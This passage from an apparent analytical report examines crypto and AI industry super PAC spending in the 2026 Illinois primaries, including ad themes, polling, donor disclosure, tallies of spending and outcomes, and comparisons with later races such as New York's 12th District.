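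Both companies also had practical reasons to support the final bill. They already published safety frameworks, and a common standard in three large states was easier to follow than three different ones. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the requirements "modest" relative to the technology and worried that they might become a lasting norm instead of a first step. OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements are consistent with that concern, since companies rarely endorse rules that would require them to change much.

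The companies' lobbying only partly matched the super PAC fight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future, which wants national rules in place of state ones, yet OpenAI endorsed a state law. The two positions were consistent because OpenAI treated the Illinois law as a step toward a national standard. Anthropic's position in Springfield was closer to that of the Public First network, whose nonprofit it had funded.

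### No sign that the primaries changed votes

There is no evidence that the March primary results influenced how legislators handled these bills. The main proposals were public before the primary. Neither Moore nor Schweikert mentioned the primaries when explaining the package. The senators they quoted cited the lack of federal action, the examples of California and New York, and the rapid spread of AI. The outside threat Cunningham discussed came from the Trump administration.

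The super PACs had also given state legislators little reason to worry about their votes on AI in particular. Think Big spent its Illinois money promoting Jackson and Bean, neither of whom sat in the legislature, and attacked no one. Robert Peters, who had co-chaired the state's AI task force, lost, but the crypto industry paid for the ads against him.

La Shawn Ford, who had beaten Fairshake's campaign in the 7th District, co-sponsored SB 315 on the day the House passed it, as did dozens of other representatives. By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so voting for it took little courage. A vote on HB 4705 over the objections of a major AI company with a super PAC behind it would have better tested legislators' willingness to defy the super PACs, but they never had to take one. Fear of the super PACs could still have made some legislators more cautious in the private negotiations,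 but nobody involved has said so.

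## Why the ads rarely mentioned crypto or AI

The tech industry groups chose themes that would move Democratic primary voters, few of whom cared much about crypto or AI policy. According to Brown, the groups' ads and fliers "only occasionally alluded to their industries" and mostly focused on fighting Donald Trump and supporting liberal policies. Pro-Israel groups allied with AIPAC had used the same approach for years and did so again in Illinois.

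### The ads side by side

The last column of the table relies on reporters' descriptions of the ads, so it could miss a passing mention.

| Sponsor | Candidate | Main claim | Industry or cause named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Against Stratton | Tied to Michael Madigan and to an ICE contractor's money | No |
| Protect Progress | For Kelly | A "real progressive" praised by Barack Obama | No |
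| Fairshake | Against Ford | Indicted on 17 counts and guilty of tax fraud | No |
| Fairshake | Against Peters | A "corporate pawn" | No |
| Think Big | For Bean | Challenged Wall Street banks | No |
| Affordable Chicago Now | For Miller | Expanded health care and challenged ICE | No |
| Elect Chicago Women | For Fine | Fought health insurers and masked ICE agents | No |
| Chicago Progressive Partnership | Against Abughazaleh | A conservative | No |

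The last two rows come from the 9th District, where the crypto and AI groups were not major spenders. Chicago Progressive Partnership, another group linked to AIPAC, attacked Kat Abughazaleh from the left, although she was one of the most left-wing candidates in the race. Washington Monthly reported that its evidence was two articles she wrote in high school in 2016. The group also praised Bushra Amiwala, a long-shot leftist, as "the real deal", and Amiwala demanded that it take the ad down. The New Republic concluded that the group wanted to split the progressive vote.

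Leading the Future, Think Big's parent, used very different language for Republicans. Before the Texas primary in early March, its Republican affiliate ran an ad promoting the House candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad came closer to the network's real interest by mentioning his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but it didn't explicitly mention AI. The network wanted the same AI policy in both states, so its ads must have differed because they were aimed at different voters.

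Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Axios that people with money will run ads on "whatever they need to" to get the political outcome they want. David Weigel, who covered the Illinois races for Semafor, wrote that these super PACs campaign on the issues their strategists think will work with Democratic primary voters, not on what their funders hope to achieve.

### How few voters choose on crypto or AI

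Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked adults which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy got 27% and technology or AI got 2%. Crypto did not appear among the listed answers at all. Two other polls asked voters to pick the most important issue:

- In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of likely voters chose AI and 17% chose political corruption.
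- In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), taken in May in competitive districts, 1% chose AI and 15% chose government corruption.

Even when pollsters asked directly about crypto, only 4% of the 2,035 adults in a Politico poll said they would weigh a candidate's position on it when deciding how to vote, according to Cointelegraph's *Only 4% of US voters consider crypto in candidate choice* (2026).

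These polls cover voters of both parties and came after the Illinois primary, so they are only a rough guide to what Chicago Democrats cared about in March. But the gap between AI and the economy is so large that Democrats very likely ranked the economy higher too. In April, only 7% of senior Democratic congressional staffers thought AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues, compared with 94% for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

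There is some evidence that AI matters more than this. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found AI quickly gaining importance and already ahead of guns and abortion. But AI also leads those issues in Puck's poll, by 2% to 1%, so ranking above them is weak evidence of its importance. Campaigns started to use the issue once they could connect it to household bills. MPR News (2026) reported that by September, ads from both parties were linking data centers to rising energy costs.

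The themes the groups used instead had strong support among Democrats. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 88% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris agreed that the country is "rigged for the elite", compared with 64% of everyone surveyed. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 81% of Democratic voters thought of their 2026 vote for Congress as a vote against Trump. An ad calling Peters a corporate pawn or tying Stratton to an ICE contractor drew on beliefs most of its audience already held.

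### Whether the industries were also hiding something unpopular

Naming the industries in the ads could have put voters off. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) found that 45% of adults thought investing in crypto was not worth the risk and 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. Respondents were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate backed by a group favoring looser AI rules than one backed by a group favoring stricter rules. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

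Crypto appears to poll even worse among Democrats. *Democrats circulate anti-crypto poll ahead of vote* (Mueller, 2026) described a survey of 800 Democratic primary voters in which 84% viewed candidates backed by the crypto industry unfavorably. Crypto itself was less popular than oil companies or Wall Street. The exact figure deserves some suspicion because Senate Democrats were circulating the poll before a vote on crypto legislation, and the polling firm would not say who had paid for it.

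It is hard to tell how much the ads avoided crypto and AI because the industries were unpopular, and how much because voters weren't interested. The best clue comes from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is on the other side of the AI debate. It wants stricter AI rules, which most people support, so it had much less reason to avoid the subject. But its ads in North Carolina praised Representative Valerie Foushee for making the ultra-wealthy "pay their fair share", taking on ICE and protecting manufacturing jobs, according to The New Republic. This suggests that lack of interest would have been enough to keep crypto and AI out of most of the Illinois ads, even if both industries had been popular.

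The crypto industry has sometimes claimed that crypto policy influences how people vote. Before the 2024 election, a crypto lobbying group promoted a poll as evidence that many people would support a pro-crypto candidate regardless of the candidate's other policies. White, in *Annotated*, called the group's summary of the findings "incredibly misleading". If Fairshake had believed there were many such voters, it would have had good reason to tell them which candidate was pro-crypto.

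### Where the method came from

Weigel traces this kind of advertising to a 2021 House primary in Ohio. He told Illinois Public Media that a super PAC allied with AIPAC helped defeat Nina Turner, a former leader of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, without calling her anti-Israel. Its ads instead called her disloyal to Joe Biden, who was then popular with Democrats. They also cited her vote against the Democratic platform to claim that she opposed Medicare for All, which she supported.

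The Turner campaign already had the main features of the Illinois ads. The sponsor opposed a candidate for one reason but gave voters another, and it attacked a progressive for not being progressive enough. That line of attack makes sense in a safe Democratic seat, where calling a candidate too left-wing may win that candidate votes.

According to Weigel, AIPAC's allies later also began to hide who was paying. He described a 2024 House primary in Portland, Oregon, in which a super PAC attacked a left-wing candidate and denied that it was connected to AIPAC. Filings after the election showed that it was.

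Fairshake used the approach on a larger scale in 2024, when its network spent more than $133 million on ads that made "zero mention of crypto", according to The Nation (2026). White told the Washington Examiner that the Illinois spending was very consistent with the strategy the industry had developed that year. No evidence has emerged that crypto strategists copied AIPAC's allies, and any group with a lot of money and an issue few voters care about could arrive at the same idea.

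Ads that never mention the sponsor's issue carry a risk, because they give voters no reason to move toward the sponsor's position on it. In a February 2026 special primary in New Jersey, an AIPAC affiliate attacked Tom Malinowski, a longtime supporter of Israel who had considered putting conditions on aid. Its ads portrayed him as corrupt and close to Trump on immigration. Malinowski narrowly lost to Analilia Mejia, a much stronger critic of Israeli policy, Washington Monthly reported.

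### What a viewer could find out about the sponsor

Each of Fairshake's Illinois ads ended with a statement that Fairshake was responsible for its content. The name doesn't suggest crypto, and only 3% of adults in the Politico poll had heard of the group, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. Still, a viewer who searched for Fairshake could easily learn what industry it represented and which companies funded it. Its ads left viewers uninformed mainly because few people look up the name at the end of an ad.

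Finding Think Big's donors took an extra step, because its filings led to Leading the Future, which names its donors but which only 9% of survey respondents had heard of. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and its Republican counterpart were concealing who made their ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the allegation that the two committees sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations whose official addresses were mail centers.

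The AIPAC-linked groups revealed far less, since they did not disclose their donors until after the vote. Weigel said Elect Chicago Women had a website created in January with generic text about women in politics. Even Laura Fine, whom the group supported, told the New York Times that she was "kind of hitting a wall" when she asked the groups backing her to name their donors.

### The case against such ads, and the replies

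The main complaint is that voters can't take the sponsor's motive into account. The sponsor decides which candidates' faults viewers hear about, even when the accusations are true. Fairshake ran an ad about Ford's old tax case but none about Jackson's prison sentence. A viewer who knew that a crypto group had paid for the ad could have guessed the reason for that choice.

Peters argued that this does the most harm in working-class districts like the 2nd. He said people with two jobs have little time to follow politics, and ads like these take up much of it.

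The winners also have no mandate on the sponsors' issues. Weigel pointed out that nobody can tell how much the public supports the crypto rules the industry wants, because the industry doesn't ask for that support in its ads. If Bean votes to override state AI laws, she can't say her voters chose that in a primary where the ads were about health care and Wall Street. For the same reason, Stratton's victory doesn't show that voters wanted strict crypto regulation.

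Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes the crypto industry, worried in The Intercept that cynical attacks on corruption would eventually make genuine ones less effective. Voters who hear the charge too often might stop believing it, though nobody has shown that this happened in Illinois.

Defenders can argue that the ads are protected speech. Bill Scher, the Washington Monthly editor who attacked the Illinois ads as dishonest, agreed that any organized group should be free to speak, but he wanted the groups to be open about their agendas and party leaders to expose those that weren't. Free speech is a strong argument against banning the ads but a much weaker one against requiring earlier disclosure. The Supreme Court has struck down spending limits while leaving disclosure rules in place, as Weigel noted. Congress could therefore probably require groups to name their donors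 before a primary, though it has shown little interest in doing so.

Another reply is that candidates do the same thing. Brian Mackey, who interviewed Peters for Illinois Public Media, said he had seen Democrats accuse one another of secretly supporting Trump. Krishnamoorthi and Stratton each attacked the other's donors while relying on friendly super PACs. Krishnamoorthi told Semafor that Stratton had started the race with "four or five super PACs coming in for her". The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but voters can punish a candidate for a misleading ad, whereas they can't vote against Fairshake. Kang said this lack of accountability tends to make super PAC ads more negative.

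Reporters identified many of the sponsors before the vote. On March 6, Schulte told ABC7 viewers about Fairshake's funding and Ford's vote to regulate crypto. A week later, WBEZ traced $26.9 million of the super PAC money in four House primaries to crypto, AI and pro-Israel groups. Others worked out the AIPAC connection by comparing the groups' vendors and consultants. Voters who followed the news closely could learn who was behind most of the ads, but most people probably saw the ads far more often than the reporting.

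### Whether exposure made the money a liability

Stratton tried to turn Fairshake's spending against Krishnamoorthi by calling the group "MAGA-backed". The label was shrewd because Democrats knew what they thought of Trump, while hardly anyone knew Fairshake. Brown quoted the political scientist Brian Gaines as saying that the public had not yet formed clear opinions about the tech industry groups.

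Weigel said Stratton's campaign had found that the ads and mailers connecting her to ICE backfired, mostly downstate, where she couldn't afford many ads of her own. They made her better known, and voters didn't believe that JB Pritzker's lieutenant governor was on ICE's side. She did better than expected downstate. But this was the winning campaign's own analysis, and such an implausible attack could have failed even if nobody had known who paid for it.

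One caller to the Illinois Public Media program became suspicious of the money because she knew how much political mail costs and had received at least five nearly identical mailers about Stratton and ICE shortly before the election. She remembered the sender as Progressive Values Illinois, the group backed by Krishnamoorthi supporters, not Fairshake.

Publicizing a group's support for a candidate worked most clearly in the 9th District, where the group was AIPAC. At a February forum, a moderator asked the candidates whether they took money from Trump donors. Fine was the only one who held up a green "yes" sign, and the campaign of Daniel Biss, who went on to win, spread the clip. Weigel said the campaign found that AIPAC's backing was very unpopular with voters, and that Fine's support stopped growing once they knew about it.

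AIPAC was a much easier target than Fairshake. Turner had struggled in 2021 to explain to voters what AIPAC was, but by 2026 many Democrats knew the name. An NBC poll that Weigel cited found that 57% of Democrats viewed Israel negatively and 13% positively. Even so, Miller won after Peters attacked her over the same backers, and Bean won after Junaid Ahmed attacked her over hers.

Crypto money could become a similar liability as more voters learn about it. In Puck's July poll, 55% of voters disapproved of the Trump family's crypto businesses, which gives Democrats an easy way to tie the industry to a president they dislike. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Politico that his party's best approach was to "make their spending an issue". In Illinois, though, Stratton also had a popular governor's support and nearly $12 million in friendly advertising, so her win doesn't show how well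 that approach works by itself.

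## How much was spent and how much of it succeeded

Super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries spent about $16.9 million on the Illinois congressional primaries. About 85% of that money went to efforts that failed, but the groups got the result they wanted for about half of the candidates they spent money on.

### Every crypto and AI expenditure

| Group | Candidate | For or against | Amount | Candidate's result | Did the group get its way? |
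|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Juliana Stratton | Against | $10,000,409 | Won | No |
| Fairshake | La Shawn Ford | Against | $2,479,136 | Won | No |
| Fairshake | Robert Peters | Against | $817,066 | Lost | Yes |
| Protect Progress | Melissa Bean | For | $557,012 | Won | Yes |
| Protect Progress | Robin Kelly | For | $285,009 | Lost | No |
| Protect Progress | Juliana Stratton | Against | $119,643 | Won | No |
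| Protect Progress | Nikki Budzinski | For | $83,860 | Won | Yes |
| Protect Progress | Raja Krishnamoorthi | For | $30,183 | Lost | No |
| Think Big | Jesse Jackson Jr. | For | $1,430,036 | Lost | No |
| Think Big | Melissa Bean | For | $1,138,421 | Won | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **$16,940,775** | | |

The Fairshake amounts come from Legis1, which counted spending through July 31. They add up to $13,296,611, which matches the total in Fairshake's FEC report for January through May. By the end of July, Fairshake had not spent money in its own name on any other race in the 2026 cycle.

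Fairshake spent $10,000,409 against Stratton, slightly more than the $9.9 million that reporters found in the filings before the vote. The Associated Press correctly reported the total as "more than $10 million."

Most of the other amounts come from Tech Influence Watch and Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unsigned site that lists individual purchases. Protect Progress's FEC report for February lists two mailings for Budzinski at $41,930 each, so the tracker version that showed only $41,930 for her had left one out. Kelly's total is the least certain because it is about $51,000 higher on the dashboard than on Tech Influence Watch.

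### Why the totals differ

Soon after the vote, White counted $14.2 million in spending by crypto groups, while the crypto rows in the table total $14.4 million. Late corrections may explain some of the difference, since Follow the Crypto shows that the groups marked several of their last purchases as estimates. Adding Think Big's $2.57 million to White's count gives about $16.8 million.

By March 12, WBEZ had found $26.9 million in spending by crypto, AI and pro-Israel groups in four Chicago-area House primaries. Committees tied to AIPAC spent $20.5 million of that, leaving $6.4 million from crypto and AI groups, which matches the table's total for those districts.

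The Associated Press total of "almost $20 million" is about $3 million higher than the table's. About $1 million of the difference is for the campaign against Jackson that Jobs and Democracy PAC cancelled. The other $2 million is harder to trace but most likely comes from the Senate race. The AP reported that the crypto groups spent "millions more" supporting Krishnamoorthi and Kelly, but the filings show about $315,000.

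The AP may also have included state races. Making Our Tomorrow, a committee backed by Meta, spent about $750,000 on four candidates for the state legislature, according to IPM Newsroom. But the AP story mentions neither Meta nor the legislature, and that money would not close the gap.

### Scoring by dollars and by candidates

The first method asks how much of the money went to efforts that failed.

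| | Total spent | Spent on efforts that failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto groups | $14.4 million | $12.9 million | 90% |
| Think Big | $2.6 million | $1.4 million | 56% |
| Together | $16.9 million | $14.3 million | 85% |

White's own figure for the failed crypto money was $12.8 million, also 90%.

This score depends heavily on the Senate race, which took 62% of all the money. A swing of less than eight points would have given Krishnamoorthi the win over Stratton. If that had happened and every other result had stayed the same, only 25% of the money would have gone to efforts that failed.

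The second method is to count candidates. The crypto groups got the result they wanted with three of five candidates: Peters, Bean and Budzinski, but not Stratton or Ford. This count treats the small sums spent for Kelly and Krishnamoorthi as part of the campaign against Stratton. If those two are counted separately, the record is three out of seven. Think Big got the result it wanted with one of its two candidates.

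Meta's committee backed one winner, Paul Kendrick, and three losers, including Jamie Andrade, a sitting state representative. Including these results with Think Big's lowers the AI industry's record from one win out of two to two out of six.

Counting candidates has the opposite flaw from counting dollars, because it gives two mailings for Budzinski the same weight as $10 million against Stratton.

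The press verdicts mostly depend on how success is measured. Fortune ran Brown's story under a headline saying the industries "mostly lost", which is true when measured by dollars spent. The story described "mixed results" in the House races, where the groups got the result they wanted for three of five candidates. DL News reported "big wins" for the crypto industry after counting Miller, Bean and Budzinski, although the crypto groups had spent nothing on ads supporting Miller.

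The Washington Examiner reported in *AIPAC and crypto money falls short in Illinois primary races* that only one of Fairshake's four preferred candidates had won. It did not name the four and attributed Think Big's money for Jackson to crypto.

AIPAC's results show how much a group can raise its success rate by redefining its goal. Its allies backed candidates in four Chicago-area House primaries and won two. According to The American Prospect (2026), news reports the day before the vote said that AIPAC's main surrogate groups now only wanted to stop six candidates, including Peters and Junaid Ahmed. All six lost, so AIPAC could claim a 100% success rate by that measure, rather than 50%.

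The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that 53 of the 58 candidates that crypto super PACs spent on in 2024 won seats in Congress. That is 91%, compared with 60% in Illinois if the crypto groups won three out of five. The decline is hard to interpret because five candidates are a small sample and several of the 2024 candidates faced little competition.

### How much the crypto victories prove

White argues that the crypto groups won only where success was already likely. One way to test this is to ask how a group that made the same choices would have done if its ads had no effect.

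The group could easily have got the results it wanted in all three races without having any influence. Budzinski, whom it backed, was an incumbent with far more money than her opponent and would have won anyway. Peters, whom it opposed, was one of ten candidates, had been polling well behind Jackson, and would very probably have lost anyway. Bean, whom it also backed, was less certain to win, but she had a small lead before the advertising started.

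The defeat of a candidate who was already in third place is especially weak evidence of an opposing group's influence, because the group gets credit if any of the other nine candidates wins. Ads to help Donna Miller overtake Jackson would have been a much better test of Fairshake's influence, but AIPAC's allies paid for those.

The failures don't prove that the ads had no effect, either. Both methods count the $2.5 million spent against Ford as a complete failure, whatever his margin of victory. Stratton and Ford were also the only candidates Fairshake attacked who had a good chance of winning. A group that attacks strong candidates will lose more often than one that backs favorites, even if its ads are just as persuasive.

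### The other money in the same races

The American Prospect put total spending on the open Senate seat and the four open House seats at $92 million. The crypto and AI groups accounted for about 18% of that, and in each race at least one other spender outspent them.

| Race | Crypto and AI groups | A larger spender |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | $10.4 million | Krishnamoorthi's campaign: more than $28 million |
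| 2nd District | $2.2 million | Affordable Chicago Now, for Miller: $4.4 million |
| 7th District | $2.5 million | United Democracy Project, mostly for Melissa Conyears-Ervin: $5 million |
| 8th District | $1.7 million | Elect Chicago Women, for Bean: $3.9 million |

In the open House races, the tech groups won only when AIPAC's allies were on the same side. Fairshake opposed Peters while AIPAC's allies promoted Miller, and AI and crypto groups both supported Bean alongside Elect Chicago Women. Jackson, whom Think Big supported against AIPAC's preferred candidate, lost. Being on the same side as AIPAC's allies did not always bring a win, since Ford beat both them and Fairshake. There were too few races to separate the effect of the tech money from that of the larger AIPAC-linked spending.

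Bean benefited from outside spending against Ahmed, her closest rival, as well as from the money spent promoting her. Tech Influence Watch lists $664,000 in spending against Ahmed, none of it from the tech groups.

A given sum also had less effect because more money was competing with it. In 2022, the last time the Chicago area had House primaries without an incumbent, super PACs spent $1.1 million supporting Jonathan Jackson and $1.5 million supporting Delia Ramirez, WBEZ reported. Both won. Think Big's $1.43 million for Jackson's brother would have been a major intervention in 2022, but in 2026 it was about a third of what one group spent on Miller.

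IPM Newsroom reported that all of Pritzker's endorsed candidates in heated primaries won, including Margaret Croke, who was running for state comptroller. Fairshake had no role in her race, so her win suggests that Pritzker's support helped Stratton beyond the money he gave. But popular governors also tend to endorse people who can win.

In the 7th District, The American Prospect thought Danny Davis's endorsement was enough for Ford to survive the attacks. Advertising for Conyears-Ervin also couldn't undo the fact that Chicago had paid $100,000 to settle lawsuits by staffers who said she had retaliated against them for warning her about misusing public funds. Voters who turned against Ford because of his old tax case therefore had a reason not to choose her either.

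### What research on political ads suggests

Most experiments find that political ads have small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomized experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Ads tested during the primaries were no more effective than those tested in the fall.

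That study measured the effect of watching one or two ads about famous candidates. A heavy television campaign may do more. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment conducted with Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 reelection campaign. The experiment randomized when his ads started in different media markets and how often they ran. A week of heavy advertising raised his support by roughly five points, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

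Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their party's candidate.

Television ads also seem to matter more in races that voters know less about. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied general elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where voters are often similar but see different amounts of advertising. They found much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

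None of these studies covers a House primary with a dozen candidates, but together they suggest that conditions in Illinois favored advertising. Voters could not use party labels to choose between candidates, many of the candidates were little known, and the ads ran close to the vote, so their effects had little time to fade. The ads could plausibly have shifted the vote by a few points.

An effect that size would have mattered differently in each race:

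- **7th District:** Ford won by three and a half points, so the ads could have beaten him by moving fewer than two points of the vote directly to Conyears-Ervin.
- **Senate:** Stratton won by almost eight points, so the ads would have had to move nearly four points directly to Krishnamoorthi.
- **2nd District:** Peters lost by 28 points, so no plausible effect of Fairshake's ads explains his defeat.

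Fairshake's failure to defeat Ford is more surprising than its failure to defeat Stratton, even though it spent four times as much against Stratton. It spent roughly $25 against Ford per vote cast in his primary, compared with about $8 against Stratton in hers. It also had an old criminal case to use against Ford. The ads may have lost him a point or two, but too few of those voters went to Conyears-Ervin.

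The experiments also tend to measure the effect of one campaign's ads alone. In Illinois, several sides were advertising at once, so some of the effects probably cancelled out. Krishnamoorthi had been on television for seven months when Fairshake's ads began, so most viewers would have learned little about the choice from one more ad.

Researchers could still learn more from the Senate race by comparing counties just inside and just outside the Chicago television market, where Fairshake bought large blocks of time. They would need station records for every advertiser, because Pritzker's super PAC and Krishnamoorthi also bought different amounts of time in different markets. Without those records, researchers could easily attribute the effect of other advertisers' spending to Fairshake.

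### Whether losing campaigns can still deter legislators

Fairshake may also have wanted to make campaigns harder for politicians who vote for crypto regulation, even if they win. A legislator considering a bill like Illinois's crypto law now has to weigh the possibility of millions of dollars in attack ads. Ford had to explain a 14-year-old indictment in the last weeks of his campaign while facing a group that spent five times what he had raised.

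If this was the aim, Fairshake pursued it cheaply in Illinois. It began 2026 with $191 million in cash and spent about 7% of that on its three campaigns in the state. From January through May it earned $2.7 million in interest on its bank deposits, more than it spent attacking Ford. The industry could afford many more defeats like that one, and they would still serve the aim as long as other politicians noticed them.

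Fairshake's attacks could influence other politicians only if they knew the reason for them. Its ads never mentioned crypto, so politicians learned the reason from news reports and political gossip. That may have been enough, because politicians follow campaign news much more closely than most voters do. The same ads could therefore have served two purposes, using the old tax case to persuade voters and the sponsor's name to send a message to other legislators.

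But the threat was probably not very effective. Fairshake attacked only two of the 115 legislators who had voted to pass the crypto bill. Both were running for Congress, so legislators with no plans to leave Springfield could reasonably ignore the threat. Ford's victory also showed that a candidate with a strong local base could survive such a campaign, and Stratton used Fairshake's attacks to rally her supporters.

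Schulte reported a week and a half before the primary that Ford did not regret his vote. When he cast it in 2025, he did not know it would lead to attacks when he ran for Congress, so his experience can't show how legislators behave when they expect to be punished. Any deterrence would show up in later votes.

The crypto tax that Illinois enacted in June is weak evidence against it because the tax was part of a budget bill, and legislators often accept provisions in a budget that they would not support separately. The AI law that passed in May is even weaker evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

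A successful attack on an incumbent would frighten members of Congress more. Protect Progress later spent nearly $5 million to unseat Al Green, a longtime Texas congressman, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). They could see his situation as much closer to their own than Ford's.

If the threat of super PAC spending deters politicians, the best evidence would be a change in behavior among those with the most to lose. State legislators who want to run for Congress should become less willing to support crypto regulation after March 2026 than colleagues who don't want to run. Members of Congress facing primaries should become more cautious than those who are retiring. Researchers would also have to account for other reasons politicians change position, such as new provisions in a bill or pressure from party leaders.

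Looking only at votes could miss much of the effect, because a legislator who is afraid of Fairshake may never file a bill, or may quietly weaken one before a vote. Finding that would take interviews, drafts of bills or the groups' internal messages. Illinois will provide one public test in the spring of 2027, when legislators can still soften the state's crypto law or delay its July 1 deadline for companies to register.

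## Whether later 2026 contests followed the Illinois pattern

In March, Illinois looked like an early setback for the crypto and AI industries, which had "spent big and lost often", as Matt Brown wrote for the Associated Press. They did better in primaries elsewhere. Crypto groups won most of the competitive ones they entered, and Alex Bores of New York, the AI industry's main target, lost his. The November results were more like those in Illinois, with both industries losing most of the close races they had spent money on, including an Ohio Senate race on which crypto groups spent $64 million.

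### Alex Bores and the two AI networks in New York

The closest parallel to the Illinois House races was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Jerrold Nadler was retiring, and Kamala Harris had carried the district by 64 points, so the primary would effectively choose his successor. According to Altimari and McIntire's *Artificial interference*, the best-known candidates were the state assemblymen Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer and prominent critic of Trump.

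Bores, a former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Think Big began spending against him in December 2025. It had spent about $2.4 million by the end of March, according to Transformer, and eventually spent $8.16 million, nearly six times what it spent on Jesse Jackson Jr. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent less than $500,000 for Bores by the end of March, but Transformer puts its final total at $15.03 million.

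This race was much more openly about AI than any Illinois race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. Pro-industry ads attacked state AI rules directly. Bores presented the primary as an early chance to elect a member of Congress who wanted to regulate AI, and he warned that the spending against him would deter other legislators from trying. His past job at Palantir, which he said he had quit over its immigration work, also became an issue.

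Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, who finished second to Lasher. But Lasher did not oppose state AI laws. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

After Bores lost, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin thought Leading the Future had not celebrated because it knew it had not caused the loss. Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*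 (2026), which summarizes his comments to The Intercept.

Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores better known, but the $15 million spent supporting Bores must have helped too. Calvin is also right to doubt that Leading the Future beat Bores. Lasher had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10.4 million supporting him by mid-June. As in the Illinois races, it is hard to tell what effect the tech money had because a larger spender with other goals was also involved.

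By wins and losses alone, New York was a success for Think Big and an expensive failure for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The policy result was much better for Jobs and Democracy PAC, since the seat went to another supporter of the same law. The outcome also gave state legislators little reason to avoid AI bills. In Utah the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate.

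The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's method could not work for AI. Few voters pay attention to crypto, so a group can punish the industry's critics without starting an argument about the industry. But Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI, so attacking Bores drew attention to his cause.

That explains the New York campaign fairly well, but it fits Illinois less well, because Fairshake's attacks on Stratton and Ford failed even though few voters cared about crypto. It is also unclear how much AI mattered to most voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in choosing a candidate for Congress, though more people cited other issues, such as the cost of living. The poll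 found wider concern than polls that ask for a single top issue, but people can easily call many issues major.

### Valerie Foushee: AI safety money for an incumbent

Jobs and Democracy PAC tried a more cautious approach in North Carolina before committing most of its money to Bores. Between February 19 and 23, it reported spending about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee in the 4th District primary, more than three times what it had spent on Bores by the end of the month. Think Big spent nothing for or against her, so the rivalry between the two networks, which dominated the New York race, was absent.

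In the Foushee campaign, supporters of AI regulation used some of the same methods as its opponents. They backed a sitting member of Congress and, as in Illinois, ran ads about subjects other than AI. Incumbents usually start with a large advantage, so helping one is a weak test of whether ads work, but it can build goodwill with a legislator who already votes on AI policy.

### Jasmine Clark and crypto's better primaries

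Protect Progress had its own chance to recover within weeks of the Illinois vote, in the Democratic primary for Georgia's 13th District. On April 10 it began buying ads for Jasmine Clark, a state representative who went on to win the nomination. The purchases listed by Follow the Crypto total $2.76 million by April 28, slightly more than Fairshake had spent against Ford. Most of the money paid for media time, and the rest went mainly to mailings.

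The crypto network spent most of its money in Illinois on attacks, but in Georgia it spent almost all its money promoting Clark. It also spent $56,045 there on a mailing against the longtime congressman David Scott, the only attack on a Democrat in the crypto groups' listed purchases between the Illinois primary and the end of April. The network later spent $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida, but he won.

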